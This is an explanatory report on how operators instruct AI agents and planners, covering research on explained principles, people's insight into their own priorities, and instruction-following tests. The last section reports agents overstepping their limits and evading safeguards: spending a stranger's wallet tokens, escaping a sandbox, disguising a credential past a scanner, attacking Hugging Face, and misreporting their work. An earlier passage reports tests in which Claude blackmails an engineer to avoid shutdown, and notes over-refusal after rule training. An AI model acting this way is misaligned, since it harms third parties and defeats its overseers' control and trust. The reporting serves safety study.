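The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where yₙₖ is 1 if image n shows digit k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives to that digit. The second term penalizes wrong reasons. Aₙⱼ is 1 if a person has marked pixel j of image n as irrelevant, and the derivative after it measures how much the network's output would change if that pixel, xₙⱼ, changed slightly. The term is zero if the network's output doesn't depend on any marked pixel. The last term keeps the network's parameters, θᵢ, from growing too large. The coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ weight the second and third terms.

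Ross and colleagues report that the penalty overcame the problem with the grey squares. They also tested it on small coloured images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. Without guidance, the network always learned the corner rule. When they marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule instead. With careful training, marking 50 images was enough, about 0.2 per cent of the set.

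Needing so few marks saves a lot of work, but it also means that 50 wrong marks could change how the network treats every image. Someone who marked the digits instead of the grey squares would train the network to read the squares. Ross and colleagues chose a penalty over a strict ban partly because human marks may be imprecise.

Their method can also help somewhat when people can't say what the right reasons are. Software trains one network, finds the inputs it relies on most, and penalises reliance on those inputs when it trains the next. Repeating this produces several networks that are accurate for different reasons, and an expert can choose among them. A doctor might not think to forbid a particular shortcut but could recognise it on seeing it. Ross and colleagues cite a real case in which a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were at lower risk, when the lower risk came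 from the better care hospitals had been giving them.

### Written feedback and spoken corrections

Developers often simplify feedback given in sentences before they train a model on it. Tayal and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who says that one response is better than another because it addresses an unusual situation that the other overlooks. In preference training, a common method, the data records only which response the reviewer preferred, so the model has to infer the reason from many such comparisons. Other methods keep all the words and train the model on the original request, the criticism and the improved answer together.

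Keeping the words can cause a different problem. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, found that language models apply feedback where it doesn't belong. A model that has read "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" may stop using them in messages to friends as well. To prevent this, the researchers used three groups of requests for each sentence of feedback. GPT-4 wrote the first two groups to suit the feedback, and the third was a fixed set from an existing collection:

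- Requests to which the feedback applies. If a user wants only code in reply to specific Python questions, one of these might be a request to write a queue in Python.
- Requests that look similar but fall outside it, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing.
- Unrelated requests, such as when the Haitian revolution began.

The model answers all the prompts as it normally would, then revises its answers to the first group to follow the feedback. Training teaches it to prefer the revised answers in that group and to keep its original answers in the other two. The retrained model followed feedback about as well as a model with the feedback in its prompt, and it overgeneralised 30 per cent less.

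GPT-4 had to guess how broadly to apply each piece of feedback. A reason could reduce the guesswork. For example, "No emojis to my boss, because she finds them unprofessional" suggests that the rule also covers emails to the board and would stop applying if the boss started using emojis herself.

Spoken corrections to robots usually have to take effect at once. Tayal and colleagues report that, in work by Sharma and others, short spoken corrections could fix a mistaken step without disturbing the rest of a robot's plan. A 2025 system by Kim and others uses images from the robot's camera to resolve ambiguous instructions. The main difficulty, according to Tayal and colleagues, is that an instruction can refer to a long task ("make coffee"), one stage of it ("go to the kitchen") or a single movement ("close the gripper"). Similarly, "too close" could be a complaint about the last movement or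 the whole route. Adding a reason, as in "too close, the cup is hot", would make clear which one the speaker meant.

### Comments on a military plan

A military staff compares several *courses of action*, which are different ways to carry out a mission, before the commander chooses one. *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, is a research agenda for AI systems that would draft these plans and revise them in response to the staff's comments. Officers would be able to correct a plan, add constraints or announce a change of objective, both before and during the operation. The paper cites earlier work in which people and a language model revised disaster-relief plans together, and describes military planning as a harder problem that remains unsolved.

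One unsolved problem is how the system should handle conflicting comments from different people. In an invented example, an engineer says "not the bridge" and an intelligence officer says "not the ford". Without reasons, these orders leave the force no way across the river. But if the engineer adds that the bridge can't carry tanks, and the intelligence officer adds that the enemy can see the ford in daylight, the system could send the trucks over the bridge and the tanks through the ford at night. Neither would need to give way, because the plan is consistent with both reasons.

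Madison and colleagues suggest that a system could give more weight to people with more expertise, but they also want it to pass on critical information that only a few people have. Distinguishing facts from values could help. The commander should decide how many losses are acceptable, but whether the bridge is still standing is a question of fact, and a sergeant who has just seen it knows better than the commander does.

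They also expect units to lose contact with headquarters. A unit that can't ask for new orders will face choices that nobody at headquarters foresaw, and Sumers and colleagues found descriptions more useful than instructions in this situation. Suppose a unit is ordered to "hold the bridge, because the enemy must not cross before Friday." If the bridge collapses, the unit can work out from the reason that it should watch for another crossing, whereas "hold the bridge" alone would be little help.

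### Principles with and without their reasons

Companies that train language models have to prepare them for situations nobody has foreseen. They can train a model on examples of good behaviour or explain why the behaviour is good. Anthropic compared the two approaches by testing Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 took the bad option 22 per cent of the time, averaged over three kinds of dilemma.

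They first trained the model on about 10,000 responses to similar dilemmas. The assistant behaved well in every response, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. They then generated new responses using extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its values, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant again behaved well in every response, but it more often explained why. Training on the best of these sets cut the rate to about 3 per cent, and a larger version cut it to about 1 per cent.

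A set of even more distant examples matched the result of the larger set with about one twenty-eighth of the text. In these conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice in line with the *constitution*, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. The result depended heavily on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues left that step out, the rate rose to 19 per cent.

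These large differences suggest that reasons help a model in situations unlike its training examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results suggest the same. Anthropic had trained it on dilemmas similar to the tests, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods, although the two models differ in other ways too.

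It is less certain that the reasons themselves made the difference, because the instructions behind the best set of responses also told the assistant to oppose deception, be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. Those responses may have shown better judgement as well as more explanation. A comparison with responses that showed the same conduct but gave no explanations would have separated the two effects.

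Kutasov and colleagues compared examples with and without reasons, not rules with and without reasons. Training on rules works to some degree. *SpecAlign* (2026) generated training data from a written specification, and three models followed the specification's rules better after training on that data. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained models to make their behaviour and their stated rules agree, and agreement improved even for principles that were not in the training data. When the training changed the models' behaviour, the researchers had to mix in ordinary instructions to keep the models from refusing every request. A model that refuses everything breaks very few prohibitions, and a bare list of prohibitions does not indicate that this is the wrong way to obey them.

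A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on a list of rules and another on the same rules with their reasons, using equal amounts of text. Both copies would then get cases where following the letter of a rule defeats its purpose, like the airstrip with no ambulance. A third copy could learn the same rules with false reasons. If models generalise from the reasons, that copy should make the mistakes that the false reasons imply.

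## Whether people can state their own priorities and reasons

Sliders and stated reasons both assume that operators know what influences their decisions. An operator who doesn't may set a slider to a weight that doesn't match their real priorities, or give an AI system a false reason in good faith. Psychologists have argued about this assumption since the 1960s, mostly by studying how people judge things like stocks, job applicants or rental homes. The evidence suggests that people can often report how much weight they give to the factors they intend to consider, but rarely notice influences they wouldn't count as reasons.

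### Inferring weights from judgements

To check what someone says about their priorities, a researcher needs another measure of them. *Policy capturing* gets one from the person's own judgements. Suppose a dispatcher rates 60 possible diversions from 0 to 100, and the researcher knows the flight time, hospital distance and weather for each. A regression, which is a standard statistical method, finds the weights that best reproduce the ratings:

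Y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + e

Here Y is the rating, x₁ to x₃ are the airport's scores on the three factors, b₀ is a constant and e is the part of the rating that the factors don't explain. b₁ to b₃ are the dispatcher's *inferred weights*. The researcher also asks the dispatcher how much each factor matters, often by having them divide 100 points among the factors. These answers are the *stated weights*. If the two sets of weights differ, the dispatcher may not know their own priorities.

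The regression also produces R², the share of the variation in the ratings that the factors account for. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) treat the remainder, 1 − R², as a measure of inconsistency. Inconsistency does lower R², as when a dispatcher rates the same diversion 70 in the morning and 50 in the afternoon, but so does consistently following a rule that the formula can't express. Doherty and colleagues say that hundreds of studies have produced useful models this way, though the models need not match how the judge thinks.

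That gap matters when researchers use inferred weights to test self-knowledge. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks based on 11 factors. For both brokers, the effect of one factor often depended on the level of another, so no fixed set of weights, stated or inferred, could fully describe how they judged.

### The dispute over stated weights

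Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) quotes a 1971 review by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, which concluded that people had poor insight into how much weight they gave different factors in their judgments. Most of the people in the reviewed studies were clinical psychologists diagnosing patients from test scores or stockbrokers assessing stocks. Every study that compared the weights people stated with those inferred from their judgments found serious discrepancies.

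One common reading is that people overstate minor factors. A dispatcher might claim to weigh four factors at 40, 30, 20 and 10, but judge almost entirely by the first two. *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions* (John and Edwards, 1978) describes two studies that fit this reading. In Hoffman's 1960 study, people judged intelligence and sociability, and their stated weights were somewhat more even than those inferred from their judgements. Summers and colleagues found the same in 1970, when people judged the future growth of poor countries. Their participants also claimed to use far more factors than had a statistically significant effect on their judgements.

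The way the weights were calculated may explain part of this pattern. Both studies inferred each factor's weight by multiplying its regression weight by its correlation with the judgement. If the factors are uncorrelated and all the scores are on a common scale, those two numbers are equal, so the result is the regression weight squared. Suppose the real weights of three factors are 57, 29 and 14 per cent. Squaring them and rescaling to 100 per cent gives 76, 19 and 5, so a person who correctly stated the real weights would seem to overstate the minor factors. John and Edwards report a similar effect for Slovic's two brokers. The brokers' stated weights agreed closely with a simple measure of each factor's effect, but a measure based on squares made their inferred weights look more extreme. A factor with a small real effect can also easily fail to reach significance when there are few judgements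 to analyse.

Correlated factors cause more trouble. If flight time and distance flown rise exactly in step, the ratings can't show which one the dispatcher used. Weights of 0.6 and 0 fit as well as 0.3 and 0.3, so a dispatcher who truthfully says that distance doesn't matter may look mistaken. John and Edwards suspect this problem in a study by Permut, where 14 people ranked ten qualities of a good instructor and then evaluated hypothetical instructors. The average correlation between the rankings and the inferred weights was 0.55, but many inferred weights were negative, as if people had marked instructors down for good qualities. Permut did not report how strongly the qualities were correlated, so the suspicion is unconfirmed.

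John and Edwards say that the 1971 conclusion is no longer justifiable, if it ever was. They prefer to compare the evaluations each set of weights produces, because quite different weights can rank options in almost the same order. In a 1975 study they describe, Cook and Stewart had people judge financial aid applicants on three facts and graduate school applicants on seven. The table shows how much of the variation in these judgements each set of weights accounted for. The row for stated weights is an average over seven ways of asking for them.

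| Weights | Financial aid, 3 facts | Graduate school, 7 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred from the judgements | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Stated | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Equal | 0.62 | 0.39 |

Stated weights achieved two-thirds of the possible improvement over equal weights when there were three facts, and about half when there were seven. The comparison slightly favours the inferred weights, because Cook and Stewart did not test them on new judgements. A planner with as many factors as NASA's is closer to the seven-fact task.

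Operators still have reason to care about weights, even though equal weights did well. Older research on mental tests found that weights hardly matter when the factors rise and fall together, but John and Edwards argue that this seldom applies to decisions. Once the planner has dropped every airport that another airport beats, the remaining ones are good on one factor at the expense of another, as A was fast but far from a hospital. The choice then depends heavily on the weights.

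Experience may make weights harder to state. In another study that John and Edwards describe, stockbrokers' average stated weights correlated only 0.34 with their inferred weights, compared with 0.79 for students. Slovic, one of the researchers, suggested that the students had recently learned how to evaluate stocks, while the brokers did it more or less automatically. John and Edwards see support for this in a study of job preferences, but in that study stated weights predicted people's evaluations about equally well whether they had experience of the job (a correlation of 0.62) or not (0.67). Inferred weights predicted evaluations much better for experienced people (0.80) than for the others (0.41), so experienced people may simply have judged more consistently.

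### Importance without a range

A sincerely stated weight can still be useless to a planner. When airport D widened the range of flight times, a dispatcher with unchanged priorities needed to give time more weight. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments that tested whether people make such adjustments. When people directly stated the importance of each factor, they did not adjust their weights to the range of the options.

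This isn't necessarily a failure of self-knowledge. A dispatcher who gives time 60 points out of 100 both before and after D appears may be correctly reporting how important time is to them in general, but a weighted sum requires a different quantity.

The same experiments also tested swing weights and trade-off weights, two methods that state each factor's range in the question. With the trade-off method, the dispatcher might say how many minutes of flight time they would give up to have a hospital 2 km from the runway instead of 20 km. The answer gives the planner a usable exchange rate, but John and Edwards point out that the method may ask people to compare options that are best on one factor and worst on every other, which may not exist.

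People also seem to weigh the same factors differently when they rate options one at a time than when they choose between them. If so, a dispatcher may have no single set of weights to report.

### Better self-knowledge than expected

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people knew how much weight they gave each attribute of a choice much better than the older research suggests. About 240 people in each of three experiments made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes. In two experiments the options were rental homes, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the third they were real films, and participants later had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. Everyone then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had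 used any of three common shortcuts, such as deciding on one attribute alone.

Software worked out which weights and which method best fitted each person's choices. An ordinary weighted sum fitted best for only 40 per cent of people. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone used one, so they may have attributed to people an error that was in the researchers' model. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that studies of this kind compare two attempts to recover a person's policy, one by statistics and one by asking the person. If the results differ, either attempt may have failed.

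The average correlation between people's stated and inferred weights was 0.80 and 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. Between 35 and 47 per cent of people also correctly reported the exact combination of shortcuts they had used, compared with 17 per cent expected from guessing. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and their average prediction was only 0.44.

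People might have done this without any insight, by remembering their choices and working out what they implied. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. Observers reported the weights less accurately than the people who had chosen did, with average correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. The people who chose must therefore have known something about their decisions that observers could not infer from the choices.

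The experiment resembled using a planner in one important way, because participants saw a fixed list of factors with a value for each. But they had 100 choices to learn the range of every factor, and the researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. A dispatcher with a sick passenger chooses once, with their attention on the passenger. Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits that Morris and colleagues measured, including people's own ratings of their insight, predicted accuracy. An airline therefore couldn't use such a questionnaire to find the dispatchers whose slider settings it should trust.

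Farber (2026), a student thesis on food choices, found much less awareness among 471 people. Only 12.9 per cent ranked first the attribute that their choices suggested mattered most to them. But each person made only 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes, which is little evidence for estimating nine weights. Errors in those estimates may partly explain the low figure.

### Explaining a choice afterwards

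Giving a reason in words differs from dividing points among listed factors because the person also has to find the factors. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people who explain a judgement usually report what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than recalling how they reached it. The explanation is correct when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows was meant to produce both correct and incorrect explanations. Women read the file of an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five things:

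- whether the file made clear that the applicant was attractive
- whether it described an excellent academic record
- whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk
- whether she had been in a serious car accident
- whether the participant expected to meet her

Each participant rated how much she liked the applicant and how intelligent, sympathetic and flexible the applicant seemed, then said how each detail had affected each rating. The experimenters calculated the real effects by comparing participants who received a detail with those who did not. A separate group of observers saw no file and only answered questions such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for her.

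The participants' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects for intelligence, but −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility. Most people know what is supposed to count as a sign of intelligence, such as a good academic record. The observers were just as accurate about intelligence, with a correlation of 0.98, and about as inaccurate on the rest. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on the same common-sense theories. They propose that a correct report should count as self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

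The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Each correlation is calculated from only five details, so a figure of 0.14 is compatible with almost any degree of real insight. The figures are also averages over participants, so they wouldn't show whether a particular woman knew that she was unusually influenced by looks. Critics reanalysed the data with different statistical tests and found evidence that participants did have some access to their own thinking. They also complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and suggested studying when people can report them.

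Morris and colleagues applied the test that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed, and their participants passed it even though the observers had seen every choice. This result conflicts less with Nisbett and Wilson's findings than it seems to, because a film's plot is an obvious reason to watch it, whereas Nisbett and Wilson's best evidence concerns influences that hardly anyone would think of as reasons.

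In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop chose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were in fact identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson admit that some of these people may have wanted to avoid looking silly. Even so, position could also affect choices when planners list airports in rank order. A dispatcher might prefer Cheyenne partly because it is listed first, yet sincerely cite its trauma centre as the reason.

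People are also likely to miss the influence of things that did not happen, and of tone of voice and posture, which they have few words to describe. A dispatcher might be uneasy about an airport because its tower was slow to answer, but blame the weather. People can also fail to notice that their views have changed. In a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman, high school students discussed the busing of schoolchildren to achieve racial integration with someone the researchers had secretly briefed to argue against their view. Most of the students who had favoured busing came to oppose it, and on average they remembered having opposed it from the start, although they knew that the researchers had their original answers. An operator whose priorities shift during a long mission may also believe that they never changed, so a dated record of earlier reasons would be more reliable than the operator's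 memory.

### When a report is more reliable

Defenders of verbal reports distinguish what people say while they work on a problem from the answers they give later when asked to explain what they did. Nisbett and Wilson studied the later answers. They concede that their experiments don't show what people could report if a researcher interrupted them during a judgement, or warned or trained them to watch their own thinking. The participants in the experiments by Morris and colleagues received such a warning, which may be one reason they did well.

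Nisbett and Wilson expect a report to be accurate when the real cause is easy to notice and plausible, and there are few other plausible causes. They also expect reports to grow less accurate and more stereotyped over time, as people forget details and fill the gaps with common-sense theories. If they are right, an operator should give a rationale along with the instruction rather than in a debriefing an hour later. Forest's operators explained only after the experiment that they had been limiting risk, so they were in a worse position to know why they had acted as they did.

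Reports are also fairly accurate where a profession teaches explicit rules. Nisbett and Wilson expect car mechanics to know how much weight they give each symptom of ignition trouble, because someone taught them those weights. To test whether stockbrokers have any further insight, they suggest asking each broker what weights a neighbouring broker uses. If those weights predict the broker's own judgements as well as the weights the broker claims to use, the broker is only reciting what the profession teaches. A dispatcher who recites the airline's rules may still be giving the planner a good instruction, since the airline wants dispatchers to follow them.

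### Skill without words

An experienced operator can see that a plan is wrong before knowing what is wrong with it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell, because they can perform skilled actions and make fine distinctions without being able to describe how.

A 1931 experiment by Maier shows this. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to hold one and reach the other. Most never thought of the hardest solution on their own, which was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. After several minutes Maier, apparently wandering about the room, set one of the cords in motion. Participants typically found the solution within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some participants had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which other tests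 had shown to be no help. All of them credited the twirled weight and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

These people found a good solution but were wrong about how they had found it. Someone following a rule based on their explanation would have twirled weights. A dispatcher may likewise have a sound hunch about an airport but explain it badly.

In *Instructive artificial intelligence (AI) for human training, assistance, and explainability*, Kantack, Cohen and colleagues (2021) at Johns Hopkins concluded that players of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, could not accurately state how much weight they gave to different factors. The researchers built software to play the game, scoring each move as a weighted sum of 12 factors suggested by human players. They started with weights meant to describe how people play, but had to change them considerably before the software could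 predict human decisions. The evidence is thin, because all 376 decisions came from one of the researchers, and the best version of the software agreed with only 64.2 per cent of them.

Kantack and colleagues also show that different sets of weights can explain the same decisions, and that a difference in weights can look just like a difference in how someone sees the situation. If one dispatcher sends aircraft to icy airports more often than a colleague does, their choices alone may not show whether the first dispatcher cares less about ice or believes the runways are less slippery.

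The paper's proposal for teaching people the game suggests a way around the problem. It advises telling players to value some kind of move more or less than they do now, because they can do that without knowing how much they currently value it. An operator can correct a planner in the same way. To say "Give time more weight than this plan does", a dispatcher only has to notice that the plan on the screen is too slow. The instruction doesn't specify how much more weight to give, so the dispatcher has to check the next plan and correct it again if necessary.

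### What nobody can inspect

An engineer who doubts a planner's recommendation can read the planner's weights, change one factor and run the calculation again. A neural network is much harder to interpret, but engineers can still record its activations and rerun it with a different input. An AI teammate has no comparable way to check an operator's stated priorities or reasons. It receives a sentence or a slider position, and perhaps a record of earlier choices that a learning method could compare with what the operator says now.

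Operators can't inspect themselves in this way either. A dispatcher who wonders whether the order of the list influenced them can look at it in a different order, but they will remember their first choice. Experimenters avoid this problem by comparing many people or many decisions, which isn't possible in a single emergency. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to feel sure of a cause whenever it is noticeable and plausible, even if it had no effect, so feeling certain doesn't show that the dispatcher is right. People may also have a motive not to know. *Self-Knowledge*, a review article, calls this the most commonly cited explanation for why people don't know themselves. A dispatcher might prefer not to recognise that they avoid Cheyenne because of a mistake they once made there.

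Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are paying attention to, what they feel and what they plan to do, at least better than anyone else does. A dispatcher is the best authority on a goal such as "I want an ambulance crew with her within 20 minutes", but has much less of an advantage over an observer in explaining what caused a decision, as in "I rejected Cheyenne because of the drive to the hospital." Operators would probably give more dependable answers to "What do you want this change to achieve?" than to "Why did you reject the plan?"

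Operators can also learn about their priorities by seeing weights inferred from their own judgements. Doherty and colleagues report that showing people these weights helps them learn a complex judgement task much better than telling them how each case turned out. In training, dispatchers could judge enough invented diversions to produce reliable weights, then decide whether they approve of the priorities they see.

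### False explanations and good instructions

Most of this research examines whether people correctly report what caused their judgements. A planner needs information about what the operator wants it to do, and a stated reason can provide that even when it is wrong about what caused the operator's judgement.

Suppose the dispatcher turns down Cheyenne because of that old mistake but believes the reason is ice on the runway. The stated reason is a false account of why the dispatcher objected, but it is still a good instruction if the runway is icy and the dispatcher wants the planner to avoid ice. A runway report can confirm the ice, and the dispatcher can confirm the priority by looking at which other airports it rules out. Neither check depends on what caused the original objection. Conversely, a dispatcher who said "I chose Denver because it was on the first line" might be describing their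 reason accurately, but no planner should act on it.

The same is true of weights. A dispatcher whose choices favor whatever is at the top of the screen would not want the planner to copy that preference. John and Edwards note that even trained experts are poor at combining several pieces of information at once, so decision analysts ask for weights one factor at a time and leave the combining to a formula. When stated and inferred weights differ, the person may have described their priorities correctly and then failed to apply them. The difference alone doesn't show which set the planner should use.

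A false explanation does cause harm when the real reason was a good one, as when the dispatcher was worried about ice but mentioned the traffic. Checking the facts won't always catch the mistake. Suppose the dispatcher was put off by a slow answer from Cheyenne's understaffed tower but blamed ice on the runway. If there was ice, the runway report would support the wrong reason.

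## Whether the AI did as it was told, and how the operator can know

Suppose the dispatcher knows exactly what is wrong with Cheyenne and says, "Take the soonest airport, because she needs an ambulance crew." This time the listener is an *agent*, here meaning a system built on a language model that carries out a task by itself over many steps. The aircraft may still go to the wrong place, even though the instruction and the reason are both right. The instruction doesn't cover what to do if the soonest airport is closed. The airline's standing orders may contradict it, or the agent may lose track of it after an hour of other messages. The agent may also choose an airport that meets the literal instruction but defeats its purpose.

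OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, reported failures of all these kinds in its own agents in 2026.

### How a correct instruction goes wrong

No instruction covers everything, so an agent has to fill the gaps. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a research model asked to update a crypto trading app and get it running on a test network. The network charges fees in tokens with little real value. The prompt didn't give the model any tokens or permission to spend them. After the model failed to get free tokens, it searched accounts whose recovery phrases, which work like passwords, were public. It found an account with enough tokens and used them to pay the fees.

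The model's logs show that it considered whether it had permission, then concluded that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. Giving a reason for the task might not have helped, since "we need to see the app running" is an argument for finding the fees somewhere. The operator needed to state in the prompt what the model should do when it got stuck, such as stop and ask.

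Instructions can also conflict. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work for very long periods. Its operators had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results to GitHub, a public site for code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. When its *sandbox*, the closed environment that should have kept it off the outside network, blocked the submission, the model spent an hour finding a way out, whereas earlier models had given up at that point.

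The same account describes how the model tried to take a shortcut when it had a problem to solve. It noticed that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions, and it tried to extract them from the system that evaluated the entries. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised the credential it was using and tried again. Copied answers would have satisfied the literal instruction "solve this problem". A reason should be more useful here than in the case of the tokens, because a copied answer is worthless to an operator who has said "we want to know whether you can solve it". The reason works only if the model gives that purpose priority over the score.

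### Many instructions and long conversations

Lapses in memory are easier to measure than shortcuts. Researchers give a model instructions that a program can check, such as a word to include or a set number of paragraphs, then add more instructions or lengthen the conversation.

*When Instructions Multiply* (2025), by Harada and colleagues, reports that GPT-4o, given one instruction at a time, always supplied a title when asked, included the required keywords 98 per cent of the time and wrote the right number of sentences 73 per cent of the time. Failures become more likely as instructions are combined. A model that follows each of ten instructions 90 per cent of the time, independently, will follow all ten only 35 per cent of the time.

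Harada and colleagues, whose work Kutomanov (2026) reviews in *Instruction Capacity*, found that the share of answers satisfying every instruction fell steadily as the number of instructions rose to ten. The number of instructions alone predicted this share with an error of about 10 per cent. With ten instructions, the share was 0.657 according to a language model acting as judge, but 0.213 according to a program. An operator who asked a second AI to confirm that the first had followed its instructions could therefore be badly misled.

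In a 2025 test called IFScale, 20 models wrote business reports that had to include between 10 and 500 given words. With 500, the best model included 68 per cent of them, and most of the errors were omissions. As the list grew, GPT-4.1 got steadily worse, while some reasoning models were almost flawless up to a certain number of words and then deteriorated quickly. The sudden drop is probably harder on operators, because they can't predict it from a long record of success.

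Eliav, also in Kutomanov's review, tested five models with 10 to 160 rules. By 80 rules, nearly every answer broke at least one, regardless of the rules' format or position in the prompt.

These tests mix instructions of different difficulty, so Kutomanov built one that uses only a single kind of instruction. Each rule replaces one word with another in a meaningless text, so there is exactly one right outcome each time a rule applies. GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95 per cent of its replacements correctly, but only about half as many rules when the text contained as many words to replace as possible. That model is small and old, so the result is weak evidence about current systems, but researchers could use the method to compare them in the same units.

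Instructions from real work are harder to check and often harder to follow. AgentIF tests models on long, partly conditional instructions from actual agent applications, and the best model fully satisfied fewer than 30 per cent of them. In AdvancedIF, which uses expert-written dialogues with up to 20 criteria each, GPT-5 scored 77.9 per cent, though a judge model did the marking.

SEQUOR (2026), which uses 50-turn conversations, is the most relevant test for an operator who directs an AI through a long mission. Compliance with a single constraint fell by more than 11 per cent between the first turn and the last. It fell by more than 38 per cent with several constraints at once, and by more than 40 per cent when the constraints arrived one after another, as they do when an operator corrects an AI along the way. Replacing a constraint midway restored compliance to its original level, but compliance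 then declined faster than before.

Repeating instructions can improve compliance. In an earlier test with conversations of up to 20 turns, restating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 percentage points on average. Mittal (2026) gave models a demanding task alongside their instructions and found that repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often brought compliance back to between 90 and 100 per cent. Models therefore seem to have more trouble finding the instruction among everything else than carrying it out. Mittal also found that the demanding task hardly affected compliance with prohibitions but cut compliance with requirements for the end of an answer by up to half. An AI teammate may thus follow a dispatcher's "no icy runways" more reliably than "and call the hospital when you've finished", though nobody tested instructions with such serious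 consequences.

OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. After it trained the long-running model to remember them, the model stayed within its instructions for longer.

### Noticing a limit and crossing it

Forgetting doesn't explain every incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype the company never intended to release. The agents continued despite doubts they raised in messages to each other, which ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes. Some asked whether taking a useful dataset was within the scope of the task, and one suggested that they needed permission.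 Another called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and added, "Could be risky. Yet goal solution."

The UK's AI Security Institute saw similar behaviour when it tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, in simulation. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it attacked simulated targets even though its instructions ruled out anything not listed. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently if it recognised the simulation.

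In a flight planner's terms, the testers had given the model a constraint, but it seems to have treated it as a weight. It registered the limit, weighed it against finishing the task, and gave priority to the task. Repeating the instruction would do little to change that.

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, and cited this kind of problem. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. By OpenAI's measure, it was more deceptive than its predecessor. It was also better at finishing difficult work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before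 a task is complete, and that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying in scope.

An agent has to get past some obstacles to be of much use, but if it gets past all of them, it will bypass the ones that someone put there on purpose. The operator wants it to work around a broken link and leave a locked door alone, but often hasn't told it which obstacles are deliberate.

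The successor came out on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems after a series of incidents, and had by then resumed it without internet access. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report on the new models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which reports that the two GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

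How often agents exceed their orders is uncertain. In mid-October, OpenAI's public list had 19 incidents. A month later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, alleging that it had lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing and had disclosed 27 of those cases, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). Infobae reports no court ruling on those figures, and neither count is accompanied by the number of runs without incidents.

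### Seeing the effect in advance

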